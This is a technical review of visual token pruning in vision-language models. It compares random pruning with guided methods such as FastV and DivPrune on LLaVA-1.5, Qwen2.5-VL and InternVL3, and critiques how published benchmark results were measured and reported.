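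Doubling the image's width and height spreads the detail over 8×8 patches, or 16 merged tokens, which brings the probability back to 85%. It also quadruples the number of tokens, both before and after pruning. The share of tokens kept stays the same, so a paper that reports only this share omits the input resolution, which changed the probability.

The sketch ignores attention in the encoder, which may leave enough of the detail in a neighbouring token to answer a question about it. One surviving token also doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because a word spread over 16 patches is hard to read from any single one. The figures of 85% and 38% indicate the direction of the effect, but benchmark scores may not follow them closely.

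### Enlarged images and fixed token counts

In the Qwen models, the person running the evaluation limits image size with two image processor settings, min_pixels and max_pixels. The processor resizes any image outside these limits. The defaults allow 4 to 16,384 visual tokens per image, and Qwen suggests 256 to 1,280 to balance speed and memory.

VLMEvalKit, an open-source program for running benchmarks, sets the minimum for Qwen-VL models to 1280×28×28 pixels, which is Qwen's suggested maximum, and the maximum to 16384×28×28, according to its *Quickstart*. The documentation mentions benefits for tasks that need high resolution, such as reading documents, but states that there is "no practical basis" for the setting.

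A 336×336 image gives 144 tokens at its original size. VLMEvalKit requires at least 1,280, and the smallest square grid that meets this minimum is 36×36, which enlarges the image to 1008×1008 and gives 1,296 tokens. Pruning 88.9% of these leaves 144. A paper could then report that pruning 88.9% of the tokens did little harm, even though the language model receives as many tokens as it would from the original image without pruning.

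Enlarging an image interpolates pixels without adding detail, so neighbouring tokens become more alike. This helps every pruning method. It should help random pruning more than guided methods, because each detail now covers more tokens and a random sample is more likely to include one of them. An evaluation that enlarges its images may therefore overstate how much pruning the model tolerates at normal image sizes, and how closely random pruning matches guided methods there.

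This could affect two papers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In *Beyond Attention or Similarity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present CDPruner, which chooses tokens that are both varied and relevant to the question. They fix the input at 1008×1008 pixels, which gives 1,296 tokens, and run the benchmarks with VLMEvalKit. In *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?*, Song, Ham and colleagues (2026) introduce CoRePruner, which combines a similar selection with attention scores that stay stable when the image changes slightly. They also start from 1,296 tokens.

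Song and colleagues do not explain how they got this number. Their appendix mentions only the official image processors, which at their default settings would give a different count for each image size. They probably used the same 1008×1008 input as the CDPruner paper. Of the 24 scores they list for FastV and DivPrune, 23 are identical to those in the CDPruner paper, which suggests that they reused that paper's results. If they did use that input, they enlarged any image of less than about a million pixels.

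The effect on an ordinary photograph would be large. At 640×480 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL would produce about 23×17 = 391 tokens. After enlargement to 1,296 tokens, "keeping 39.5%" leaves 512, more than the unpruned photograph would produce at its own size. Each kept token then accounts for 600 pixels of the original photograph, while an unpruned token normally covers 784. Keeping 256 tokens corresponds to 65% of the normal count, and keeping 128 to 33%. A square input would also squash the photograph's 4:3 shape. Neither paper's table for Qwen2.5-VL includes the obvious control, which is the photograph at its own size with no pruning, or a row for random pruning.

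With that caveat, Song and colleagues report that CoRePruner keeps 99.8%, 98.5% and 95.2% of the score with 512, 256 and 128 tokens, while FastV keeps 99.1%, 96.1% and 87.3%. These are averages over four benchmarks: TextVQA, MME and the English and Chinese versions of MMBench. Zhang and colleagues used the same four plus ChartQA (questions about charts), OCRBench (text recognition), AI2D (science diagrams) and HallusionBench (misleading images). The table shows how the four added benchmarks affect FastV's retention. The last column is calculated from the scores in the CDPruner paper.

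| Tokens kept of 1,296 | FastV, Song's four benchmarks | FastV, all eight benchmarks | FastV, the four others alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 (39.5%) | 99.1% | 97.0% | 94.6% |
| 256 (19.8%) | 96.1% | 90.8% | 85.5% |
| 128 (9.9%) | 87.3% | 79.0% | 70.8% |

If 95% is the acceptable level, FastV can remove 80% of the tokens according to the first average. According to the second, it drops below 95% somewhere between 60% and 80% removal, and on the four other benchmarks it is already below 95% at 60% removal. All three columns use the same model, method and image size.

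The choice of benchmarks also weakens an argument for the headroom prediction. Zhang and colleagues observe that Qwen2.5-VL loses more than the LLaVA models and attribute this to the compression in its connector. CDPruner retains 97.0% on LLaVA-1.5 with 64 of 576 tokens but only 85.2% on Qwen2.5-VL with 128 of 1,296. But the LLaVA average covers ten benchmarks and leaves out the charts and OCRBench. Three benchmarks appear in both averages with the same scoring: TextVQA and the two versions of MMBench. On these, CDPruner retains 93.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and 91.9% on Qwen2.5-VL, DivPrune 92.2% and 88.8%, and FastV 79.5% and 87.3%. Most of CDPruner's 11.8-point gap therefore came from the difference in benchmarks, and FastV retains more on Qwen2.5-VL than on LLaVA-1.5. The overall averages cannot support the connector explanation, though these results don't show that merging is harmless, because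 the Qwen2.5-VL images were probably enlarged.

*LearnPrunerV2* (2026) holds Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 1,280 tokens to compare pruning methods fairly. This ensures that all methods have the same starting count and the same final count. The resulting ranking is easier to trust than a general claim about how far Qwen2.5-VL can be pruned, because such a claim depends directly on the starting count.

Other papers prune from a much larger input. In *Region-Level Policy Optimization for Fine-grained MLLM Perception* (2026), the 100% baseline is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a limit of 4,096 tokens per image. VisionZip, which selects tokens by attention inside the vision encoder, is nearly lossless on high-resolution benchmarks when it keeps 50% of these tokens. For an image at the limit, that is 2,048 tokens, or 1.6 times the complete input in the CoRePruner experiments. Even with this larger input, the same paper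 reports that pruning causes scores to collapse on benchmarks dense with text.

Fixed token counts are also misleading for video. Song and colleagues give Qwen2.5-VL 6,272 tokens per video before pruning. Since the model encodes frames in pairs, this could be 32 pairs at 196 tokens each or 16 pairs at 392. The 32-pair version has more near-duplicate frames to remove, while the 16-pair version has more detail within each frame that pruning could lose.

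### What to state with a pruning result

Three items make a result on a model with variable token counts interpretable:

- the minimum and maximum number of pixels
- the mean number of visual tokens per image before pruning, for each benchmark
- the denominator of the pruning ratio

The minimum pixel limit is the setting most easily forgotten, and it determines whether small images were enlarged. For InternVL, the maximum number of tiles and the use of a thumbnail replace the pixel limits. For LLaVA-OneVision, the maximum grid of crops and the pooling threshold replace them. The mean number of visual tokens has to be reported separately for each benchmark because it can differ severalfold between a set of scanned pages and a set of web photographs.

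*How Much Can We Prune?* (2026) comes close to this. For Qwen3-VL-4B, it reports a limit of 1,003,520 pixels, counts visual tokens after merging, and records how many tokens each image kept instead of assuming the requested ratio. Qwen suggested the same limit (1280×28×28 pixels) for its earlier models, where it allowed 1,280 tokens. A Qwen3-VL token covers 32×32 pixels, so the same limit allows about 980 tokens, which is why a pixel limit can't replace a token count.

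With these items, a reader can convert one ratio into another. For example, 512 tokens are 39.5% of a 1008×1008 input in Qwen2.5-VL, but 9.9% if the paper counts from patches.

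## Establish the reference result on LLaVA-1.5

LLaVA-1.5 uses a fixed 576 visual tokens, which avoids the problem of variable starting counts. Wen and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter version on the seven benchmarks they also used for Qwen2-VL and on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

Besides random pruning, FastV and SparseVLM, they ran a simple baseline they call pooling. They describe it as averaging, but the algorithm they print divides the 24×24 grid into square windows and keeps the token in each window whose vector has the largest sum of absolute values. Windows of 2×2 leave 144 tokens and windows of 3×3 leave 64. The table gives the average score retention.

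| Method | 144 tokens kept (25%) | 64 tokens kept (11.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Pooling | 96.4% | 87.6% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |

With 144 tokens, random pruning outscores FastV on seven of the eight benchmarks and SparseVLM on six. With 64 tokens, it outscores FastV on all eight and SparseVLM on six. TextVQA, which requires reading, is the clearest exception. With 144 tokens, random pruning scores 51.7 on TextVQA, compared with 53.6 for FastV and 54.9 for SparseVLM.

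VizWiz inflates all the averages at 144 tokens. Random pruning scores 51.9 on it and the unpruned model scores 50.0, so VizWiz counts as 103.8% in random pruning's average. Without VizWiz, random pruning retains 93.8% instead of 95.0%. Excluding it doesn't change the order of the methods, but it would change the headroom for anyone who sets the acceptable level at 95%.

### How far behind is FastV?

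FastV's score on LLaVA-1.5 varies widely between papers. *Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection* (Ma, Jiang et al., 2026) reports 83.8% with 128 tokens, close to the 84.2% in the CoRePruner paper (Song et al.). *AgilePruner* (Baek, Song et al., 2026) reports 92.3%, and *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* (2026) reports 94.7%. The papers' different choices of benchmarks to average don't explain the spread, because FastV's score on POPE alone ranges from 59.6 to 72.3.

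One possible cause is how a paper counts the token budget. If "64 tokens" is an average over all 32 layers, FastV can keep only about 30 tokens in each layer after the first two, which it leaves unpruned. It will then look much worse than if it keeps 64 in each of those later layers.

The highest of these figures puts FastV nearly level with random pruning. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* and Wen and colleagues use seven of the same benchmarks and score them the same way. On these, FastV retains 94.7% with 128 tokens, and random pruning retains 95.3% with 144. It is therefore safer to say that random pruning matches FastV than to say it is five or eleven points better.

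The comparison with SparseVLM has a different weakness, since random pruning and SparseVLM may not have been run under the same conditions. At 64 tokens, Wen et al. and Ma et al. report identical SparseVLM scores on all seven benchmarks they share, so both papers probably took the scores from an earlier publication.

### Position bias

Wen and colleagues attribute FastV's poor result to the position of the tokens it keeps. They recorded which visual tokens it kept on 8,910 POPE samples. Tokens late in the sequence received much more attention from the last text token and survived far more often than the rest. The sequence runs through the image row by row from the top, so FastV mostly keeps the bottom of the picture. A POPE question can ask about an object anywhere in the image, and if the object is near the top, FastV is likely to have deleted most of the tokens that cover it.

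They don't establish why late tokens attract attention. A plausible reason is that these tokens are closest to the question, and language models of this type tend to attend more to nearby tokens. The bias would then come mostly from token order rather than from the image.

Random pruning is equally likely to keep a token from any part of the image. If it keeps 64 tokens, the top, middle and bottom thirds of the image get about 21 each on average. In any one draw, a given third will usually get between 14 and 28. Some small objects still lose all their tokens, but no large part of the image does.

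To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues built a variant called Window FastV. It computes the same attention scores at the same layer, but then divides the grid into windows and keeps a fixed number of top-scoring tokens from each. Score retention rises from 89.8% to 93.2% with 144 tokens and from 78.2% to 87.2% with 64.

The change affects only how the kept tokens spread over the image, so the experiment is good evidence that FastV's uneven coverage lowers its accuracy. The evidence is stronger at 64 tokens than at 144, where the gain shrinks from 3.4 points to 1.7 without the Chinese version of MMBench. On TextVQA, Window FastV loses 2.8 points at 144 tokens. Text often fills a small part of a photograph, in which case even coverage places most of the kept tokens elsewhere.

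Position bias may not fully explain the experiment's result. Neighbouring tokens tend to be similar, so spreading the selection also removes near-duplicates. Another experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that duplicates matter separately from position. They replaced FastV's attention score with one that favours tokens unlike the last token in the sequence, with no rule about position. This raised the POPE result from 71.8 to 82.8, above both Window FastV (80.3) and random pruning (79.4). These runs apparently also kept 144 tokens, since the attention-only results match in both experiments. On ScienceQA, though, pruning with the new score reached only 64.8, against 67.8 for random pruning.

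Selecting tokens by attention also shows no benefit once coverage is even. Window FastV, which keeps the most-attended tokens in each window, stays about two points below random pruning at both budgets. However, when Wen and colleagues reversed FastV and kept the tokens with the *least* attention, retention fell to 70.8% and 61.8%, far below random pruning. Attention scores can apparently identify a bad set of tokens, even though keeping only the highest-scoring tokens doesn't produce a good one.

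*ID-Selection* (2026) supports this reading. It uses the same second-layer attention as FastV but balances it against diversity among the chosen tokens. At 88.9% pruning, it loses 2.4% of the score across nine benchmarks, while FastV loses 23.3%.

### Locating objects and searching for them

In all eight benchmarks, the model gives a short answer about the image. In RefCOCO and its two variants, the model instead gets a phrase and must output a box around the object described. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box, divided by the area the two cover together, exceeds 0.5.

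Every pruning method does badly here. With 77.8% of the tokens removed, random pruning averages 23.2 across the eight test splits and FastV 18.8, compared with 57.8 for the unpruned model. Wen and colleagues mislabel the two pruned averages as percentages of the unpruned score retained. The next table gives both the averages and the retention calculated from them.

| Method | Average RefCOCO score | Score retention |
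|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 57.8 | 100% |
| Random | 23.2 | 40% |
| Pooling | 22.7 | 39% |
| Window FastV | 20.2 | 35% |
| FastV | 18.8 | 33% |
| SparseVLM | 4.8 | 8% |

The corrected losses are still severe. Random pruning loses 60% of the score here, compared with 5% on the question-answering benchmarks with slightly more tokens. The ranking is less certain. Nearly every score in the original table is a whole number divided by 101, so Wen and colleagues probably used about 101 examples per split. If so, each average has a standard error of up to about 1.5 points, random pruning's lead over FastV is about twice the uncertainty of the difference, and its lead over Window FastV could be chance.

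Part of the loss may also come from the implementation. *CAR* (2026), which tests pruning on the same kind of task, keeps the tokens' original position numbers for all methods because grounding depends on where the kept tokens lie. Wen and colleagues print algorithms that shorten the sequence and its attention mask, but they don't mention position numbers. If their code renumbered the remaining tokens, the model would misplace objects even when their tokens were kept.

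Random pruning also falls behind when the question determines which part of the input matters. In Visual Haystack, the model has to find the right image in a set and say whether a certain object appears in it. When given only the right image, the unpruned model scores 86.5%. Removing 77.8% of the image's tokens lowers the score to 81.3% with SparseVLM, 76.3% with FastV and 75.2% with random pruning. SparseVLM's reliance on the question helps here, while the difference between FastV and random pruning is within the margin of error. With ten images, even the unpruned model scores only 53.5%, not far above guessing, so the hardest version doesn't show which method is better.

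### A second comparison, and one benchmark that distorts it

UniPruneBench, Peng and colleagues' benchmark, compares eight guided methods with random pruning on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its seven tests for this model overlap with those of Wen and colleagues but add OCRBench and SEED-Bench-2-Plus, which both involve reading text in images. Peng and colleagues state that random pruning beats six of the eight methods when it removes 66.7% or 77.8% of the tokens. According to their scores, it beats seven at 66.7%, although it leads MustDrop, which prunes at several stages, by only 0.2 points.

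The result depends heavily on Chinese MMBench. With 66.7% of the tokens removed, random pruning scores 41.6 on it, close to the unpruned model's 43.5, but DivPrune scores 12.3. On the English version, which has the same questions and images, DivPrune scores 60.4, slightly more than random pruning, so lost image content can't be the main reason. In the CoRePruner paper, DivPrune reaches 54.8 on Chinese MMBench with only 128 tokens. Something in UniPruneBench's set-up, perhaps the form of the model's Chinese answers or the way the program reads them, seems to fail after certain kinds of pruning.

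The table shows the average scores with and without this benchmark. The averages without it are recalculated from the individual scores.

| Method | 66.7% removed, all seven | 66.7% removed, without Chinese MMBench | 77.8% removed, all seven | 77.8% removed, without Chinese MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseVLM | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 54.4 |
| Random | 52.3 | 54.1 | 50.4 | 52.3 |
| MustDrop | 52.1 | 53.9 | 52.3 | 54.0 |
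| DART | 50.0 | 54.0 | 48.7 | 53.1 |
| VisPruner | 49.8 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 54.6 |
| DivPrune | 49.0 | 55.1 | 48.3 | 54.9 |
| FastV | 47.9 | 52.1 | 45.5 | 49.6 |
| PruMerge | 44.3 | 50.6 | 43.1 | 49.4 |
| VTW | 21.6 | 25.0 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Without Chinese MMBench, random pruning drops from second to fourth of the nine methods at 66.7%, and from third to sixth at 77.8%. DivPrune rises to first place in both cases. At 66.7%, the drop in rank overstates the difference in scores, since places three to six lie within 0.3 points. At 77.8%, DivPrune leads random pruning by 2.6 points. Random pruning still beats FastV, PruMerge (which selects and merges tokens using attention in the vision encoder) and VTW. Beating VTW is only weak evidence for random pruning, because VTW removes all visual tokens partway through the language model and its scores drop sharply on most of the tests.

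With 88.9% removed, random pruning's own score on Chinese MMBench collapses to 4.9, and it ranks sixth with or without that benchmark.

Random pruning is again weak on text. With 77.8% of the tokens removed, it scores 22.2 on OCRBench, lower than every method except VTW. DivPrune scores 27.9, and the unpruned model scores 30.2.

Leaving out Chinese MMBench also brings the two papers' results for random pruning close together. In UniPruneBench, random pruning then retains 98.7%, 95.4% and 89.1% of the unpruned average at the three pruning ratios. Wen and colleagues found that it retains 95.0% when 75% of tokens are removed and 89.1% when 88.9% are removed. On these mixtures of benchmarks, random pruning can therefore remove about three quarters of LLaVA-1.5's tokens before retention falls below 95%.

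### What later methods change

Most papers on newer methods leave out random pruning, so comparing those methods with it requires combining results from different papers. Wen et al., Baek et al. and Ma et al. report the same unpruned scores on seven benchmarks, so their results are reasonably comparable. The next table shows the share of the unpruned score retained on those benchmarks with 64 tokens kept.

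| Method | Source of the scores | Score retention |
|---|---|---|
| FastV | Wen and colleagues | 74.9% |
| SparseVLM | Wen and colleagues | 85.4% |
| Random | Wen and colleagues | 87.1% |
| DART | Ma and colleagues | 92.9% |
| DivPrune | Baek and colleagues | 93.4% |
| ProViP | Ma and colleagues | 95.9% |

DivPrune's lead of about six points over random pruning agrees with UniPruneBench, which ran both methods in the same program. The lead is largest on POPE, where DivPrune scores 85.5 and random pruning scores 70.4. Random pruning can keep several nearly identical background tokens and miss an object.

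Ma and colleagues designed ProViP to improve the attention scores themselves. Each layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model computes attention in 32 parallel heads, and methods like FastV average over all of them. Ma and colleagues suspected that most heads add noise, so they measured how strongly each head's attention from the important question words varies across the image, and kept the six heads with the highest variance. In a harsh test, they cut the 576 tokens to 16 at a single layer. At layer 7, scoring with the six heads gave a POPE score 13.7 points higher than scoring with all 32. The advantage disappeared in deeper layers.

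Choosing better heads may not account for all of ProViP's lead over random pruning. ProViP first prunes visual tokens before the language model, based on their similarity to the question words, and merges the rejected tokens into the ones it keeps. That step alone retains 93.0% with 64 tokens, without using any attention heads. Ma and colleagues also ran the later steps alone, leaving 73 tokens after layer 7 and 20 after layer 15. Using the selected heads at layer 7 raised retention only from 96.5% to 97.4%. Head selection helped more when the budget was extremely tight, raising retention from 83.9% to 89.2% with 18 and 5 tokens left after those layers.

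Selecting diverse tokens can make a model hallucinate more objects, which the question-answering averages don't measure. Baek and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 describe images with and without pruning to 64 visual tokens. An object not in the picture appeared in 51.0% of captions without pruning, 57.4% with DivPrune and 45.4% with FasterVLM, which selects tokens by attention in the vision encoder. DivPrune's captions also mentioned more of the objects that were present than FasterVLM's did (76.4% against 69.3%). Baek and colleagues did not test random pruning, so it is unclear whether its even coverage also increases hallucination.

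The low overlap between good selections helps explain why random pruning comes so close. Song and colleagues compared the 64 tokens chosen by vision-encoder attention with the 64 chosen by a diversity score that takes the question into account. The two selections shared only 18% to 26% of the tokens that either one chose. Two random draws would share about 6%. Accuracy was still similar on several benchmarks, which means that many different subsets can support a good score.

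Pruning methods with similar accuracy can still differ in which questions they answer correctly and on other measures of quality. Song and colleagues tested two versions of their method on GQA, one using only diversity and one using only attention. The versions scored 58.7 and 56.0, but on 13.4% of the questions one was right and the other wrong. *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026) replaces accuracy with a preservation score on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B. With 128 tokens, random pruning comes last of six methods on both of its overall averages, and FastV scores higher than DivPrune.

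The claim to test on Qwen2-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision is therefore narrow. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 11% to 25% of the visual tokens kept, random pruning matches or beats FastV and roughly matches SparseVLM in average accuracy on general question answering. It loses to DivPrune, the best diversity-based method in the direct comparison, once more than about three quarters of the tokens are removed. The claim excludes reading text, locating objects and searching several images. If random pruning loses to DivPrune on a newer model, that alone doesn't show that built-in compression has ended its parity with FastV and SparseVLM, because random pruning already loses to DivPrune on LLaVA-1.5.

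## Compare random and guided pruning on Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3

UniPruneBench also covers Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, which both turn four patches into one visual token. Peng and colleagues tested random pruning and several guided methods on both models, so their scores are relevant to the headroom and parity predictions.

### The protocol

The benchmark has ten datasets. MME and MMBench test general ability, SEED-Bench-2-Plus and OCRBench test reading text in images, and ScienceQA tests school subjects. POPE and HallusionBench test for hallucination, MathVista and MathVision test mathematics, and MIA-Bench tests how well a model follows detailed instructions. The InternVL3 results leave out OCRBench. Peng and colleagues keep 33.3%, 22.2% or 11.1% of the visual tokens and score the answers with VLMEvalKit.

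Random pruning comes in two versions, so each guided method has a random control that prunes at the same location. Random-Pre deletes tokens before the language model, as do DivPrune and G-Prune. G-Prune passes importance scores between tokens and keeps representative ones from both foreground and background. Random-Intra deletes tokens at the language model's second layer, as do FastV, DART and FitPrune, which is designed to change the attention distribution as little as possible.

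The image limits for Qwen2.5-VL allow 256 to 1,280 visual tokens, so the strictest setting keeps 28 to 142. These limits avoid most of the image enlargement that makes other Qwen2.5-VL results hard to interpret. A 640×480 photograph stays near its original size and produces about 391 tokens, of which the strictest setting keeps 43.

### Qwen2.5-VL-7B

The table gives the average score over the ten datasets. The unpruned model averages 69.3.

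| Method | Location | 66.7% removed | 77.8% removed | 88.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | before | 59.8 | 57.7 | 52.9 |
| DART | layer 2 | 57.8 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| Random-Pre | before | 57.5 | 54.7 | 50.1 |
| G-Prune | before | 57.2 | 52.3 | 44.8 |
| Random-Intra | layer 2 | 56.6 | 53.7 | 49.2 |
| FastV | layer 2 | 56.5 | 53.0 | 44.0 |
| FitPrune | layer 2 | 48.4 | 45.2 | 39.7 |

Random pruning matches FastV here too. At 66.7% pruning, the two differ by 0.1 points at the same layer, and at 88.9%, random pruning leads by 5.2. The diversity-based methods do better than random pruning, with DivPrune beating Random-Pre by 2.3 to 3.0 points and DART beating Random-Intra by 1.2 to 1.8.

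No method comes close to keeping 95% of the score. With two thirds of the tokens removed, DivPrune retains 86% and Random-Pre 83%. Keeping 95% must therefore mean removing less than two thirds of the tokens, but Peng and colleagues didn't test lighter pruning, so their data don't show how much less.

Pruning hurts text reading most. On OCRBench, the unpruned model scores 78.3, while Random-Pre scores 54.9, 45.6 and 31.7 at the three ratios. DivPrune scores higher, at 65.4, 57.5 and 40.8, but still loses nearly half of the unpruned score at the strictest ratio.

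### InternVL3-8B

These averages cover nine datasets and are recalculated from the individual scores. The unpruned model averages 72.2.

| Method | Location | 66.7% removed | 77.8% removed | 88.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Prune | before | 70.4 | 66.6 | 63.3 |
| DivPrune | before | 69.5 | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Random-Intra | layer 2 | 67.1 | 63.9 | 60.6 |
| FastV | layer 2 | 66.2 | 65.0 | 62.3 |
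| Random-Pre | before | 64.7 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| FitPrune | layer 2 | 56.7 | 54.2 | 52.2 |

At 66.7%, FastV beats Random-Pre by 1.5 points but loses to Random-Intra by 0.9. Its advantage over Random-Pre therefore came from letting the tokens pass through the first layers before deleting them, and its choice of tokens contributed nothing. At 88.9%, where the tokens are deleted hardly matters, since the two random methods differ by only 0.1 points, and FastV beats both by about 1.6.

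G-Prune does well on InternVL3 but badly on Qwen2.5-VL, where it scores 5.3 points below Random-Pre at the strictest ratio. Peng and colleagues list G-Prune among the methods that random pruning consistently outperforms, but this is wrong for InternVL3. A guided method's lead over random pruning on one model family is therefore weak evidence that it will lead on the other, even though both families reduce patches fourfold.

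Peng and colleagues also split the pruning into two stages on InternVL3-8B. The first stage removes two thirds of the tokens before the language model, and the second removes two thirds of the rest inside it, which again leaves one ninth. Random deletion followed by FastV averages 61.2, against 62.3 for FastV alone. But all nine two-stage combinations score only 9 to 11 on MathVision, while the single-stage runs score 21 to 26, which suggests the two sets of runs were scored differently. Without MathVision, random deletion followed by FastV averages 67.6 and FastV alone 67.3, so random pruning could make the first and larger cut without lowering the average.

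The same correction removes the evidence for one of the paper's conclusions, that two stages do worse than one. DivPrune followed by FastV averages 68.9 without MathVision, and DivPrune alone 68.8. (The percentage losses printed for MME in the two-stage runs don't match the MME scores beside them. Leaving out MME as well changes both comparisons by less than half a point.)

### The smaller models

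InternVL3-1B averages 60.6 without pruning. With 88.9% of the tokens removed, it retains 82.5% of that score under Random-Pre and 86.0% under DivPrune, while the 8B model retains 84.1% and 88.6%. Peng and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate pruning better. These results support that, but the differences are only 1.6 points for Random-Pre and 2.6 for DivPrune.

Pruning inside the small model fails on some datasets. At 66.7% pruning, MMBench falls from 73.3 to 35.2 with Random-Intra and to 34.2 with FastV, while Random-Pre scores 65.5. The pattern is similar on MIA-Bench. The likely cause is that deleting tokens at layer 2 disrupts the format of the small model's answers, or that the code handles these prompts badly. Lost image content can't explain the drop, because Random-Intra scores higher than Random-Pre on SEED-Bench-2-Plus and ScienceQA.

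The other seven datasets give a more usable comparison between FastV and Random-Intra:

| FastV minus Random-Intra, seven datasets | 66.7% removed | 77.8% removed | 88.9% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | −1.6 | +0.7 | +2.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | −1.4 | +1.0 | +1.4 |

The difference changes sign in the same way at both model sizes. Each difference is small enough to doubt on its own, but together they suggest that attention scores help slightly on InternVL3 when few tokens remain. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FastV does worst relative to random pruning at that same ratio.

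For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the losses under light pruning resemble those of the larger model. Random-Intra at 66.7% lowers the MMBench score from 79.2 to 73.5 and the SEED-Bench-2-Plus score from 68.0 to 56.0. G-Prune lowers the OCRBench score from 82.3 to 54.6.

### Auditing the scores

The UniPruneBench tables contain several errors, and a reader can find most of them without running a model.

InternVL3-8B's unpruned average is printed as 70.02, but its nine scores average 72.24. The scores sum to almost exactly 20 points more than the printed average implies, a gap that one wrong digit could explain. The average must be the wrong number, because lowering any one of the nine scores by 20 would put it below DivPrune's score with two thirds of the tokens removed. The error makes G-Prune's 70.43 look like an improvement on the full model, when it is a loss of 2.5%.

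On Qwen2.5-VL-7B at 66.7%, the rows for G-Prune and Random-Pre also share six scores: 71.2 on MMBench, 57.0 on SEED-Bench-2-Plus, 54.9 on OCRBench, 80.0 on ScienceQA, 84.4 on POPE and 37.8 on HallusionBench. Two different selections of tokens are unlikely to produce so many identical scores, so one row probably contains scores copied from the other. Both rows continue plausibly at the higher ratios, so it's unclear from the table which is original. The Random-Pre figures for this setting are therefore provisional, including the 54.9 on OCRBench, although Random-Intra has a similar OCRBench score of 53.3.

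The InternVL3-8B results contain a shorter repetition, with FitPrune at 77.8% pruning and G-Prune at 88.9% both scoring 85.35 on POPE and 36.68 on HallusionBench. These scores fit G-Prune better, because if they were FitPrune's, its POPE score would rise from 82.9 to 85.4 under heavier pruning and then fall to 68.8.

A score that barely changes with the pruning ratio is also suspect. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MathVision drops from 24.3 to about 9.4 with Random-Pre at 66.7%, and is still 9.8 at 88.9%. Pruning probably didn't cause that drop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 9.9 without pruning and 9.4 with G-Prune, so the 7B model's 24.3 seems to come from different questions or a different scoring method. The MathVista scores are almost as strange. Random-Pre scores 45.7, 45.5 and 45.3 at the three ratios, while Random-Intra falls from 41.0 to 31.9.

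The MathVista and MathVision column headings in the InternVL3-8B results are almost certainly swapped. The scores under MathVista fit fractions of 304 (28.29% is 86 correct answers), the number of questions in the small version of MathVision. The scores under MathVision are multiples of 0.1, as MathVista's usual 1,000-question test would give. The swap doesn't affect the averages, but anyone comparing the two families on mathematics would match the wrong columns. The two models also appear to have been tested on different versions of MathVision, because the pruned Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores fit fractions of 3,040 (8.42% is 256 correct answers), the number of questions in the full test.

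Without the two mathematics datasets, Random-Pre on Qwen2.5-VL-7B retains 86% at the lightest pruning ratio instead of 83%. DivPrune stays first at all three ratios, and FastV and Random-Intra stay within 0.1 points of each other at 66.7%. At 88.9%, Random-Intra moves ahead of Random-Pre, 56.5 to 55.7, so the published order of the two random versions at that ratio depended on MathVista.

Pruning raises InternVL3-8B's score on MIA-Bench, from 72.2 to 80.9 with Random-Pre at 66.7%. G-Prune scores 81.6, 74.7 and 88.7 as the ratio increases. Peng and colleagues suggest that the instructions carry relatively more weight when there are fewer visual tokens. Random-Intra should then benefit about as much, but it reaches only 74.5. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the score falls from 70.2 to about 63 with Random-Pre. The rises on InternVL3 are too erratic to count as an effect of pruning. They also affect the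 ranking, since FastV overtakes G-Prune at 88.9% (61.4 to 60.1) when MIA-Bench is excluded.

Comparisons with random pruning also need an estimate of how much its score varies from one random draw to the next. Peng and colleagues averaged their timings over three runs, but they don't report this variation for accuracy. Treating every answer as an independent coin toss gives a rough upper limit. The standard deviation is then at most 1.6 points on 1,000 questions, and 2.5 points on 304 questions with a quarter answered correctly. The real spread should be smaller, because many answers don't depend on the draw, and an average over nine datasets varies less than any one of them. A five-point lead over FastV is too large to attribute to this variation, but a one-point lead on a single dataset could be due to it.

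### Three families on the same five datasets

The next table gives the mean relative change on MME, the English MMBench, SEED-Bench-2-Plus, ScienceQA and POPE. All three families have results on these five benchmarks, and using only these leaves out the doubtful mathematics and MIA-Bench scores. The means are calculated here from the scores of Peng and colleagues, who do not report them. For LLaVA-1.5, they give only one row for random pruning.

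| Method | Removed | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (Random-Pre) | 66.7% | +0.3% | −9.5% | −11.1% |
| Random-Intra | 66.7% | – | −5.8% | −11.7% |
| FastV | 66.7% | −4.5% | −6.6% | −10.5% |
| Random (Random-Pre) | 88.9% | −8.3% | −14.9% | −21.2% |
| Random-Intra | 88.9% | – | −14.7% | −20.3% |
| FastV | 88.9% | −21.0% | −10.5% | −28.3% |
| DivPrune | 88.9% | −1.1% | −9.4% | −17.5% |

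Most rows match the hypothesis about headroom. Removing two thirds of the tokens at random does not lower LLaVA-1.5's score on these datasets, but it lowers the newer models' scores by roughly a tenth. DivPrune at 88.9% shows the same order, with LLaVA-1.5 losing the least and Qwen2.5-VL the most. FastV is the exception, because at 88.9% it lowers LLaVA-1.5's score by twice as much as InternVL3's. FastV tends to keep tokens from the bottom of the image, which hurts it on LLaVA-1.5, so this result may reflect FastV's bias more than the models' redundancy.

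With 88.9% of visual tokens removed, random pruning beats FastV by 12.7 points on LLaVA-1.5 and by 8.0 on Qwen2.5-VL (using Random-Intra), but loses to it by 4.2 on InternVL3. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 have the same fourfold built-in compression but give opposite results, so compression alone doesn't determine whether random pruning beats FastV.

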